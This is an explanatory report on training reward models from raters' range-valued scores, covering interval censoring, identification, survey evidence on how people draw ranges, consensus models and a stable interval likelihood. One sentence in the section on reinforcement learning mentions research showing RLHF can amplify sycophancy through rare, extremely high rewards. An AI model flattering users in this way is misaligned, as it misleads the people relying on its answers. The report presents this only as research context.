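# Learning reward models from human ratings given as ranges

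## What is a range-valued rating, and what can a reward model learn from it?

A range-valued rating is a judgement of quality that a person gives as a lower and an upper bound instead of a single score. For example, a rater marking an answer out of ten might write "between 6 and 9". Survey researchers have tried this format, and in the experiments of *Capturing Richer Information* (2020), respondents drew wider ranges when they were less certain. Statisticians also have methods for analysing measurements known only to lie within bounds. This report covers what happens when AI developers use such ratings to train a reward model, the component that scores outputs as people would.

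### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how highly people rate the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually use one to make a chatbot. They first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. The reward model is normally a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score.

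There are two common ways to fit one. In score regression, raters mark each answer separately, and training minimises the squared gap between the model's number and the rater's. In pairwise training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

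$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z)=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over the recorded pairs, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the loss.

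Pairwise training is the more familiar method, but training on ratings from a scale is competitive with it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same prompts and answers and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Regression on a 0–4 helpfulness scale reached 93.0%, compared with 91.5% for plain Bradley–Terry training and 92.7% for a version that gave more weight to strong preferences. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison across a pool of base models and found regression ahead by a large margin. The comparison is not quite even, because the pairwise data leave out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

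But regression needs a single number as its target, and a rating like "between 6 and 9" doesn't provide one. For example, a rater might score three answers to one prompt on a scale from 0 to 10, giving answer A the range [6, 9], answer B [5, 7] and answer C [1, 4]. Each answer is assumed to have one exact score within its range, called its latent score, which nobody observes. C must have the lowest latent score because its upper bound of 4 is below the lower bounds of A and B. The ranges for A and B overlap between 6 and 7, so either could be the better answer.

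### Ordering and size

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants the reward model for. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that a given answer wins and shows that it depends on the rewards only through their ranking. Compressing all the scores into the range 6.0 to 6.1 would not change the winner, as long as their order stayed the same. So for best-of-N sampling among A, B and C, the only unknown that matters is whether A's latent score exceeds B's.

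Reinforcement learning is more demanding. It changes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, so that answers with high rewards become more probable. The usual objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. As Sessa and colleagues note, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

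Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The rewards appear in an exponent, so differences between them have a large effect.

A calculation on the running example, rather than an experiment, illustrates this. Suppose the starting model writes the three answers equally often and $\beta = 1$. If the latent scores of A, B and C are 9, 5 and 1, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time. If they are 6.1, 6 and 4, it writes A 49% of the time and B 45%. Both sets of scores fit the ranges and rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-N returns A either way.

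The exponential also gives extreme rewards a lot of weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can determine whether training makes a behaviour more or less common. Gaps that are too small can instead slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers that the policy is likely to write. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, but their experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the same conclusion.

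Ranges put limits on the gaps without fixing them:

| Gap in latent score | Smallest possible | Largest possible | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 2 | 8 | A |
| B minus C | 1 | 6 | B |
| A minus B | −1 | 4 | open |

Even in the first row, where the ordering is certain, the ratings don't determine the size of the gap. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, A is about 7 times as probable as C under the optimal policy if the gap is 2, and about 3,000 times as probable if the gap is 8. A developer who runs reinforcement learning on these ratings has to get the size of the gap from another source, because the rater did not provide it.

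### Censored scores, partial labels and stars

A range is a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ that a rater gives for one output in place of a single score. Statisticians call a value interval-censored when they know only that it lies between two bounds. The term is used in survival analysis, the study of the time until some event. If a patient is healthy at the March check-up and ill at the June one, the illness began on some unknown date in between. A value is right-censored when only a lower bound is known and left-censored when only an upper bound is known, and *Bayesian Inference of the Weibull Model Based on Interval-Censored Survival Data* treats both as special cases of interval censoring. On a 0–10 scale, a rating of "at least 8" is right-censored and becomes the range [8, 10], while "no more than 3" is left-censored and becomes [0, 3]. An exact score of 7 is the zero-width range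 [7, 7].

Raters choose their own bounds after reading the answer, whereas in the clinic the schedule of check-ups sets the bounds on when a patient fell ill.

In machine learning, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) study the same kind of data in *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets*. Each training example is labelled only with an interval, and the model must learn to predict the exact value. Their example is a photograph of the footballer Pelé at 58. Few people could tell his exact age from the picture, but anyone can see that he is between 40 and 70. Cheng, Cao and colleagues distinguish this task from regression on interval-censored survival data, which estimates the probability that an event has occurred by a given time.

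The photograph analogy is slightly imperfect because Pelé had a true age that someone could look up, whereas nobody can look up the true mark out of ten for a chatbot's answer. The latent score of a rating is therefore a modelling assumption, even if it sounds natural.

A partial label is a set of candidate labels, one of which is assumed to be true. Every range is a partial label, but a partial label can also have gaps between its candidates. For example, a rater who can't check whether a court case cited in an answer exists might think the answer deserves a 9 if the case is real and a 2 if it is not. The partial label {2, 9} records that judgement exactly, while the range [2, 9] also includes all the scores in between, which the rater has ruled out.

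A coarse star rating such as "4 out of 5" also covers a range of latent scores, but nobody records the range's endpoints. These endpoints, called cutpoints, are the latent scores at which one category changes to the next, and the analyst has to estimate or assume them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns such thresholds from data for graded comparisons like "slightly better".

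The HelpSteer2 annotations offer some evidence that answers with the same score can differ in quality. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score. That figure probably overstates how often the answers really differed, because annotators could not declare a tie. Three annotators who saw no difference and chose at random between the two "slightly better" options would all agree a quarter of the time. Chance agreement is even more likely when a pair has more than three judgements, because the dataset keeps only the three closest.

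### Identification and sample size

Without further assumptions, more ratings of the same kind would not settle whether A or B is better. Statisticians treat this as a question of identification. A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. If several values would remain possible, they make up the identified set. An ordering of two outputs is identified if it holds for every reward function in that set. Given only the ranges above, the identified set contains every combination of a score from 6 to 9 for A, from 5 to 7 for B and from 1 to 4 for C. C is last in all of these combinations, but A scores higher than B in some and lower in others, so the ordering of A and B is not identified.

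Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build a general theory of reward learning on this idea. They translate each piece of feedback into the set of reward functions compatible with it, called the feasible set, and intersect these sets as feedback accumulates. Their examples are demonstrations and comparisons, but ranges also fit, since a range from $l$ to $u$ on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ requires $l \le r(x,y) \le u$.

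Bradley–Terry comparisons can identify which answer is better but never the level of the scores, however many a developer collects, because adding the same constant to every score changes neither the fit nor the order of the answers. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) accordingly gives guarantees for the probabilities of comparisons but not for the rewards themselves. The ranges for A and B, by contrast, place both answers on the scale but don't determine which is better.

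This ambiguity can remain however many ratings are collected. If raters gave exact scores with independent random errors that had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 scores would have a standard error of 0.5, and the average of 1,600 would have a standard error of 0.05. With enough scores, any true difference between A and B would eventually show. But if 1,600 raters all give A the range [6, 9] and B the range [5, 7], the set of possible latent scores is the same as it was after the first rater.

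*Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) gives a simple example of the same problem. If every range runs from a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ below the true value $y$ to $\varepsilon$ above it, the wrong value $y + \varepsilon/2$ always lies inside the range, so even infinitely many ranges cannot rule it out.

Extra ranges help when they differ. If a second rater gives A [7, 8] and B [4, 6], and both raters' ranges contain the same two latent scores, then A must lie in [7, 8] and B in [5, 6], so A is better. Cheng and colleagues assume this kind of variation to get their guarantee. They describe a way to produce it, in which software draws intervals at random and annotators only confirm whether the true value lies inside. The variation is not guaranteed when raters draw their own ranges.

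Research on uncertain rewards has mostly dealt with ranges that a model produces. *RewardUQ* (2026) presents a common framework for reward models that report confidence bounds around each predicted reward. The bounds reflect uncertainty from learning on a finite dataset, so they should tighten as the dataset grows. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), the model also predicts an interval that should contain the true reward with a chosen probability.

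Searches of the literature up to early December 2026 found no study that trains a reward model on ranges given by raters. The nearest match is *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which trains a policy directly on reward ranges. It scores answers using a language model's judgements, measures the errors of those scores on a small set of answers with known rewards, and uses the errors to put a range around each new answer's score. Training then compares the answers in pairs and gives less weight to pairs with wide ranges. The method beat the other semi-supervised methods in the paper's tests, but it needs exact reference rewards to build its ranges, and a developer who has only raters' ranges lacks those.

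A developer who must choose between A and B can still add an assumption or a rule. Taking the midpoint of each range gives 7.5 for A and 6 for B, which favours A. If every score within a range is equally likely and the two scores are independent, A is better with probability 11/12. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which is again A, because choosing A loses at most 1 point while choosing B could lose 4. If the latent scores are 6.2 for A and 6.8 for B, all three methods lead to the worse answer.

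## What do raters mean by a range, and can they give one reliably?

A latent score makes sense only if the rater had a single score in mind but could not determine it exactly. A rater who gives answer A the range "between 6 and 9" may be unsure of its score, perhaps because it is a long medical answer and they can't tell how much of it is accurate. But the rater may also understand the answer well and think it is worth a 9 to a beginner and a 6 to an expert.

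*Capturing Richer Information* uses dice to explain the difference between two types of range. A range is disjunctive if only one of its values is correct and we don't know which, like the range [2, 12] for the total of two dice about to be rolled. A range is conjunctive if all of its values apply, like the range [1, 6] for the numbers printed on a single die.

Interval censoring treats the two bounds as incomplete information about one number, so it fits only a disjunctive range. In a conjunctive range, the 6 and the 9 are both exact observations, and further study of the answer would not bring them closer together. A statistical model of such ratings should predict both bounds, not a hidden score between them. A developer could still define the reward as the average score over all users, which must lie between the lowest and highest scores. The bounds would then be valid for that average,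 but the developer would have chosen the target, and the rater may never have thought about it.

The two readings can lead to different conclusions from the same ranges, such as 6 to 9 for answer A and 5 to 7 for answer B. If the ranges express uncertainty, either answer could be better, because the ranges overlap. If they run from the least to the most favourable user's rating, A is ahead at both ends. The bounds alone don't show which reading the rater had in mind.

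### What makes people draw wider ranges

*Capturing Richer Information* tested both readings. Forty people, most from the University of Nottingham, answered 63 questions on a touchscreen by drawing an ellipse across a scale. The left and right edges of the ellipse became the bounds. Participants were told to draw a wider ellipse to show more uncertainty, range or vagueness, so the instructions favoured neither reading.

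Participants had no trouble with the format itself. When they copied the life expectancies of pets from a chart, the average correlation between the ranges they drew and those on the chart was 0.89 for width and 0.97 for midpoint.

A second task used sets of blue and yellow marbles, arranged in five rows of seven. Participants gave one range per set for the number of blue marbles in each row. The experimenters first hid six marbles in every row, then three, then none. Hidden marbles create uncertainty, while rows with different numbers of blue marbles create a real spread. Participants reported the spread accurately, widening their ranges almost one for one with the visible difference between rows (a slope of 0.99). They under-reported the uncertainty, with a slope of only 0.78. With six marbles hidden in each row and no visible difference between rows, the fitted model predicts a range about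 4.7 marbles wide, but a range must be 6 wide to cover every possibility.

The researchers interpret this as overconfidence, which many earlier studies of confidence intervals have also found. Participants may instead have left out values that they considered possible but unlikely. The midpoints of their ranges suggest that they expected about half of the hidden marbles to be blue. If each one is blue with probability 1/2, independently of the others, between one and five of the six are blue 97% of the time. Under either explanation, ranges like these will sometimes miss the true value, whereas interval censoring assumes that they always contain it.

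The remaining questions varied how clear the wording or the picture was. Participants gave narrower ranges for the temperature in England when the question named a month. They gave wider ranges for double questions, such as whether someone likes "cooking and eating", than for either half alone. When they rated how well adjectives described them, their ranges were narrowest for common words like "talkative", wider for rare ones like "garrulous", and widest for invented ones like "brendacious".

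Two results count against using width as a measure of certainty. In one question, participants had to give the result of increasing a 10% recycling rate "by 50%", which could mean 15% or 60%. Only a minority drew a range that covered both. Most people seem to have settled on one meaning without noticing the other, so a rater who misreads a prompt may well give a narrow range. When rating invented words, most participants circled the whole scale, but some marked only the centre, as they might on an ordinary scale. A narrow range around 5 can therefore mean that the rater thinks the item is average or that they have no idea.

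### Are the widths stable?

A rater's widths would be of little use if they changed at random from week to week. In *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses*, Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024) tested this with a dual-range slider, a scale with one handle for each bound. They asked 224 people how well various adjectives described them and repeated the questions six to eight weeks later. Participants used the width to show how much their behaviour varied between situations, so these ranges were conjunctive.

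Each person's tendency to give wide or narrow ranges was fairly stable, with a correlation between the two sessions of 0.81 for adjectives about extraversion and 0.73 for those about conscientiousness. The positions of the ranges were more stable, at 0.92 and 0.87. Positions also agreed with answers on an ordinary slider, with correlations of at least 0.88, so asking for a range doesn't seem to degrade the information a single score would have provided.

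It is less clear what the widths measured. People who gave wide ranges for extraversion also gave wide ranges for conscientiousness, with a correlation of at least 0.94. If width reflected how much each trait varied, the correlation should have been lower. A simple explanation is that some people prefer wide ranges, whatever the trait. Kloft and colleagues conclude that the format may not be well suited to measuring variability in personality.

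That habit does not seem to carry over to every kind of task. Kloft and Heck (2024), in *Discriminant validity of interval response formats*, gave respondents 92 items from seven tasks, including personality ratings, estimates and judgements about language. Respondents who gave wide ranges on some items tended to do so on others in the same task, but there was no strong general tendency towards wide or narrow ranges across all seven. This is only partly reassuring for reward modelling, because scoring chatbot answers is a single type of task. A rater could have a consistent habit within it, and the width would then reflect the rater more than the answer.

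These studies also measured the stability of each person's average across many items. A developer needs to know whether a rater who saw the same answer a month later would give it a similar range, and a stable average doesn't guarantee that.

### Separating the answer from the rater

Statistical models can correct for some of these habits if each rater scores many items and each item has several raters. They also have to account for the limits of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a range centred on 5 can be 10 points wide, but one centred on 9 can be at most 2 points wide, so narrow ranges near the top may reflect a lack of room.

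*The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* (Kloft, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be. In its simulation, people's typical position on the scale was unrelated to their tendency to give wide ranges, but in the raw averages, width and distance from the centre of the scale still had a correlation of −0.74. The paper's model reduced this correlation to about zero.

The model treats a range as a division of the scale into three shares: the part below the range, the range itself and the part above it. The shares add up to 1, and the model gives them a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions:

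$$(\text{below}, \text{inside}, \text{above}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(a, e, d),$$

$$a = e^{\alpha_1(\theta_i-\delta_j)+\tau_j}, \quad e = e^{\alpha_2(\eta_i+\gamma_j)+\tau_j}, \quad d = e^{-\alpha_1(\theta_i-\delta_j)+\tau_j}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s tendency to answer high, and $\delta_j$ is item $j$'s tendency to draw low answers. Raising $\theta_i - \delta_j$ enlarges the share of the scale below the range, which moves the range up. Similarly, $\eta_i$ and $\gamma_j$ are the person's and the item's tendencies towards wide ranges. The parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly these tendencies act, and $\tau_j$ sets how consistent the responses to item $j$ are.

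In the simulations, the model needed about 20 items to estimate a person's width tendency as accurately as it estimated their position from 10 items. When Kloft and colleagues fitted it to real answers from 222 people, the overall fit was acceptable, but the model did not reproduce the widths very well. The model is also limited because $\tau_j$ controls the consistency of both position and width, although people may agree about one and not the other.

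*The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) allows the two to differ. Its model uses three steps to estimate the range that a group of raters would agree on.

**Turning the range into a location and a width.** The model starts with the same three shares. Answer A's range [6, 9] gives 0.6 below, 0.3 inside and 0.1 above. It then computes

$$z^{\text{loc}} = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\ln\frac{\text{below}}{\text{above}}, \qquad z^{\text{wid}} = \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\ln\frac{\text{inside}}{\sqrt{\text{below}\times\text{above}}}.$$

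For A, this gives a location of 1.27 and a width of 0.17. For B's range [5, 7], it gives 0.36 and −0.54. If any share is zero, the analyst first adds 0.01 to all three and rescales them, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Both numbers can take any value, so the ends of the scale no longer limit them. The formula also adjusts for the lack of room near the ends by giving a range there a larger transformed width. The ranges [8, 9] and [4, 5] are both one point wide, but the transformed width is −0.85 for [8, 9] and about −1.2 for [4, 5].

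**Allowing for the rater and the item.** Each item $j$ has a consensus location and width, written $T_j$. Rater $i$ perceives them with some error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and then reports them in a personal style:

$$z^{\text{loc}}_{ij} = a_i\,(T^{\text{loc}}_j + \varepsilon^{\text{loc}}_{ij}) + b^{\text{loc}}_i, \qquad z^{\text{wid}}_{ij} = T^{\text{wid}}_j + \varepsilon^{\text{wid}}_{ij} + b^{\text{wid}}_i.$$

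A rater with $a_i$ above 1 exaggerates towards the ends of the scale. The terms $b^{\text{loc}}_i$ and $b^{\text{wid}}_i$ represent the rater's tendencies to score high and to draw wide ranges. For example, if the consensus range for A is [6, 9], a rater with $b^{\text{wid}}_i = 0.5$ and no other bias or error would report about [4.8, 9.2]. The errors have a standard deviation of $1/(E_i\lambda_j)$, where $E_i$ is the rater's proficiency and $\lambda_j$ measures how easy the item is to judge. Both $E_i$ and $\lambda_j$ have separate values for location and width.

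The model uses Bayesian methods to estimate all of these quantities together, then converts each consensus $T_j$ back into a range on the original scale. Nobody has to supply correct answers. Raters who tend to agree with the others across many items get a higher estimated proficiency, and their ranges get more weight.

The model sets the raters' average habit to zero to make its estimates unique, so it can't detect a bias that all raters share. If every rater draws ranges that are too narrow, the consensus range will be too narrow as well.

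Kloft and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with 10 to 200 raters and 5 to 40 items. It recovered the consensus more accurately than simple means or medians in all 16 combinations, but the test favoured the model because the model had generated the data. Going from 10 raters to 50 roughly halved the error. Even with 10 raters and 5 items, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.92 for both locations and widths. Estimating each rater's proficiency took more data, and they recommend using more than 20 items for it. Even the smallest simulated panel is much larger than the three judgements per pair in HelpSteer2.

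They also applied the model to ranges from 209 people, mostly psychology students, who had judged what probabilities 16 expressions such as "seldom" and "potentially" stand for. The consensus for "fifty-fifty chance" was a very narrow range around 50%, even though many individual ranges were much wider. For "never" and "always", the model's consensus was close to the ends of the scale, whereas a few careless or unusual responses pulled the medians towards the middle.

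Expressions such as "often" suit the model because they cover several probabilities. The consensus is itself a range, so the model assumes the conjunctive reading. If raters are instead unsure about one correct score, the model gives no best guess within the range. Kloft and colleagues note that estimating a single value would require a new model that assumes where in the range each rater's best guess lies. They suggest asking raters for their best guess as a third number and telling them clearly what the bounds should mean.

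### Setting the bounds by comparison

Tying the bounds to examples can also give them a clear meaning. In *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021), the rater sees a continuous scale with five to seven previously rated items spread along it. To set the lower bound, the rater moves a handle up from the bottom and stops at the first example that isn't clearly lower than the new item. To set the upper bound, the rater moves a second handle down from the top and stops at the first example that isn't clearly higher. As a handle moves, the software also shows the nearest rated items on either side. The finished range then joins the scale as another example.

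The resulting range covers the part of the scale where the rater can't tell the new item apart from the examples. This is close to the disjunctive reading, but the width depends partly on the examples. If the examples are few or ambiguous, even a confident rater will give a wide range. The examples play a similar role to the check-up dates in a medical study.

In *Goldilocks*, the task's designer or a group of annotators starts the scale by picking a varied set of items and placing them relative to one another. These first items get single positions because there are no earlier items to compare them with.

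Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They recruited 655 workers in the United States, plus 44 who only made pairwise comparisons. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 90%. The workers judged how toxic 100 Wikipedia comments were, how filling the food in 80 photographs looked, or how old the people in 100 portraits were.

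The first study used single scores to test whether examples help workers agree. Ten workers rated each item on a scale labelled with words or numbers, and ten others used a scale labelled with examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, examples reduced the average standard error from 0.073 to 0.064 for toxicity and from 0.064 to 0.055 for food. For age, they increased it from 0.028 to 0.044. People already agree on what "40 years old" means, and replacing the number with a photograph makes the scale less clear. The full procedure therefore shows examples alongside the words or numbers.

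The second study tested whether workers become more consistent when their own earlier ratings stay visible on the scale. Each worker rated the same item three times within a sequence of 20. Showing earlier ratings had no significant effect. Workers who had changed their minds most between the first two attempts may have benefited, but that group was too small to support a conclusion.

The third study tested the ranges themselves, on toxicity and food. Five workers gave ranges for each group of ten items, while other workers compared every pair in the group and judged whether one item was higher or the two were indistinguishable. The researchers then tried to predict these judgments in three ways. With ranges, they counted a pair as indistinguishable for a worker whose two ranges overlapped. With raw scores, they checked which item each worker had scored higher. With confidence intervals,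 they pooled all workers' scores into one 95% interval per item and checked for overlap.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual results. The distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxicity | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Raw scores | 0.367 | 0.449 |
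| Confidence intervals | 0.451 | 0.597 |

Ranges came closest in both cases, but they beat raw scores by only 9% for toxicity and 6% for food. That lead may come from the examples on the scale, which workers saw when they gave ranges. Workers who gave single scores saw only labels, and the first study had already shown that examples improve agreement on these two tasks. A fairer test would compare ranges with single scores on the same scale.

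The advantage over confidence intervals is larger. Of the pairs that workers could tell apart in direct comparisons, overlapping ranges wrongly marked 22.1% as indistinguishable for toxicity and 30.9% for food, compared with 43.5% and 68.1% for confidence intervals. Disagreement between people is therefore a poor substitute for asking each person how sure they are. Ranges still often overlap, though, for items that people can tell apart when they see them together.

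The width of the ranges was almost unrelated to how much workers disagreed about an item's score ($R^2$ below 0.01 for both tasks). For example, workers disagreed about which foods were not filling, but each gave a fairly narrow range. Random widths would also produce a correlation near zero, so this result alone doesn't prove that width measures something real.

*Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023) builds on the distinction. It calls uncertainty within one person's judgement "ambiguity" and differences between people "disagreement", and measures both from ranges. Raters get more context for items that are mainly ambiguous, and discuss with each other the items they mainly disagree on. A developer could use the same idea to find out what a range means, because a range that narrows when the rater learns more probably expressed uncertainty.

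### What ranges cost

Ranges take longer to collect than single scores. Chen and colleagues report these median times for a group of ten items, including training:

| Task | Single scores | Ranges | All 45 pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 238 s | 592.5 s | 502 s |
| Food | 307.5 s | 429.5 s | 513.5 s |

Giving a range took about 2.5 times as long as giving a single score for toxicity and 1.4 times as long for food. Workers earned a bonus of 5 cents per range, 3 cents per score and 1 cent per comparison, plus fixed payments that brought median pay to around $10 an hour. The researchers argue that ranges are worth the extra time because they provide both scores and comparisons. Collecting the two separately would take 740 seconds for toxicity and 821 for food, so ranges save between 20% and 48% of the time.

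That saving depends on comparing all ten items with each other. Reward-model datasets often contain only two answers per prompt, which need a single comparison. At the speeds measured for toxicity, one comparison takes about 11 seconds and two ranges take about two minutes. The gap would probably be smaller for long chatbot answers, because reading them takes up much of the time in any format, but nobody has measured it.

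Long answers also make the *Goldilocks* procedure harder to use, because raters can't take in several long texts at a glance while moving a handle. Chen and colleagues tested it only on pictures and short comments. Answers to different prompts are also hard to compare, since a recipe is neither clearly better nor worse than a computer program. The researchers suggest showing only examples that share the same context. For a reward model, this would mean having a set of rated answers for every prompt before collecting any ranges.

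## How does an interval likelihood fit a reward model?

An interval likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the latent score falling within the range a rater reported. Training looks for the reward function that makes the reported ranges most probable. Economists call this interval regression and use it for survey answers such as "between $30,000 and $40,000". The interval likelihood suits disjunctive ranges, where the rater is unsure about a single score.

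### The loss and its gradient

Let $x$ stand for a prompt together with an answer. The method assumes that the rater's latent score $s$ is the reward plus a random error:

$$s = r(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The reward $r(x)$ is the average score that raters have in mind, and $\sigma$ measures how far individual raters' scores typically are from it. The reward can therefore lie outside a rater's range even when the range contains that rater's score.

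Under this model, the probability that $s$ lies between $l$ and $u$ is the probability that it is below $u$ minus the probability that it is below $l$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and taking the negative logarithm to get a loss, gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)\big], \qquad a = \frac{l-r}{\sigma}, \quad b = \frac{u-r}{\sigma}.$$

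Differentiating with respect to $r$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = \frac{\phi(b) - \phi(a)}{\sigma\,[\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)]} = \frac{r - E[s \mid l \le s \le u]}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The expectation in the last expression is the model's best guess at the latent score, given that it lies in the range. The table works this out for answer A's range of 6 to 9 with $\sigma = 1$.

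| Reward $r$ | Probability of the range | Loss | Gradient | Best guess at the latent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.159 | 1.84 | −1.52 | 6.52 |
| 6 | 0.499 | 0.70 | −0.79 | 6.79 |
| 7.5 | 0.866 | 0.14 | 0 | 7.50 |
| 9 | 0.499 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 8.21 |

Gradient descent raises $r$ when it is 5 or 6 and lowers it when it is 9. The update is the same as in ordinary score regression, except that the model's best estimate replaces the missing score. This estimate changes with $r$, and $r$ settles at 7.5, the midpoint of the range.

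The gradient is not zero at $r = 6$, even though 6 is within the rater's range of [6, 9]. If the average rater had a 6 in mind, half of all raters would have a lower score in mind, so the range [6, 9] would be less likely than if the average were 7.5. The loss is therefore lowest at the middle of the range, even when the rater expressed no preference for it.

The shape of the loss depends on how large $\sigma$ is relative to the width of the range. When $\sigma$ is much larger, the probability of the range is roughly its width times the normal density at its midpoint, so the loss is roughly squared error on the midpoint plus a constant. When $\sigma$ is much smaller, the loss is almost flat inside the range and rises steeply outside it.

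### Exact scores and one-sided ranges

A dataset may mix ranges with exact scores and with ratings such as "at least 8". Stata's *intreg*, the interval regression command of a widely used statistics package, handles all of these in one likelihood. With $r$ as the prediction, the losses are:

| Rating | Loss |
|---|---|
| Exact score $s$ | $\dfrac{(s-r)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \tfrac12\log 2\pi$ |
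| Range $[l, u]$ | $-\log[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)]$ |
| At most $u$ | $-\log \Phi(b)$ |
| At least $l$ | $-\log[1 - \Phi(a)]$ |

With $\sigma$ fixed, the first row is ordinary score regression.

On a scale that ends at 10, a developer can treat "at least 8" either as the range [8, 10] or as a range with no upper limit. The choice matters with normal errors because they allow latent scores above 10. With $\sigma = 1$ and a reward of 12, the loss is 3.78 for [8, 10] and almost zero for the range with no upper limit. Using [8, 10] therefore keeps rewards near the scale, while leaving out the upper limit lets them keep rising.

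The same choice arises with subjective judgements in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021). Participants saw a parameter set to a random value $p$ and could say that it was too high or too low. The paper treated "too high" as the range from minus infinity to $p$, or from 0 to $p$ if the parameter could not be negative.

The Tobit model covers a related case in which only the ends of the scale are censored. A rater who gives a 10 might have given a 12 if the form had allowed it, so the model treats 10 as "10 or more" and the scores between the ends as exact. *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression Under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) fits a Tobit model with limits at both ends by training only the final linear layer on top of a fixed neural representation. A reward model built on a frozen language model has the same structure. The paper tests the method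 on synthetic data, and its motivating case is measuring instruments rather than raters.

### Computing the loss with a neural network

The interval likelihood adds only one parameter, $\sigma$, to an ordinary reward model. Learning $\log \sigma$ instead of $\sigma$ keeps $\sigma$ positive, and Stata's command also estimates $\log \sigma$. Stata also lets $\log \sigma$ depend on other variables, which in a reward model could allow larger errors for long or technical answers.

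Computing the loss directly from its formula can fail. For example, an untrained reward model might output 0 for an answer with the range [6, 9]. With $\sigma = 1$, the loss requires $\Phi(9) - \Phi(6)$. Both values are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. Their difference becomes 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the computed loss is infinite instead of 20.7 and training breaks down.

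According to *Robust Computation of Phi(b)*, a post on the forum of the statistical programming language Stan, this happens when both bounds are far from the prediction on the same side, as here, or when the range is very narrow compared with $\sigma$.

*Computing the entropy rate of a quantized stationary Gaussian process* (2026) gives a solution in three steps:

1. If the midpoint of the range is above the prediction, replace $(a, b)$ with $(-b, -a)$. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability stays the same, but the computer now subtracts two tiny numbers instead of two numbers near 1.
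2. Compute $\log\Phi$ with a dedicated function, without computing $\Phi$ first, and combine the results as
$$\log\Phi(b) + \log\!\big(1 - e^{\,\log\Phi(a) - \log\Phi(b)}\big).$$
3. For the second term, let $z$ be the exponent. Use $\log(-\text{expm1}(z))$ if $z > -\log 2$ and $\text{log1p}(-e^{z})$ otherwise. The functions expm1 and log1p compute $e^z - 1$ and $\log(1+z)$ accurately when $z$ is close to zero.

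In the example, the first step turns (6, 9) into (−9, −6). The two logarithms are −43.6 and −20.7, so the correction term is negligible and the loss is 20.7.

The gradient must also be computed carefully, because its numerator and denominator can both round to zero. BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimisation in PyTorch, has a function that computes the log-probability with stable gradients. According to its documentation, the direct formula is inaccurate once $a$ or $b$ is beyond ±10. Starting the constant term of the reward model's final layer at the average midpoint of the training ranges also avoids most extreme values early in training.

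### What known bounds identify

The interval likelihood leaves out one part of the data: why the rater reported these bounds and not others. Let $g(l,u \mid s, x)$ be the probability that a rater with latent score $s$ reports the range $[l,u]$. If ranges always contain the latent score, the full probability of the report is

$$P(\text{report } [l,u] \mid x) = \int_l^u g(l,u \mid s,x)\, p(s \mid x)\, ds.$$

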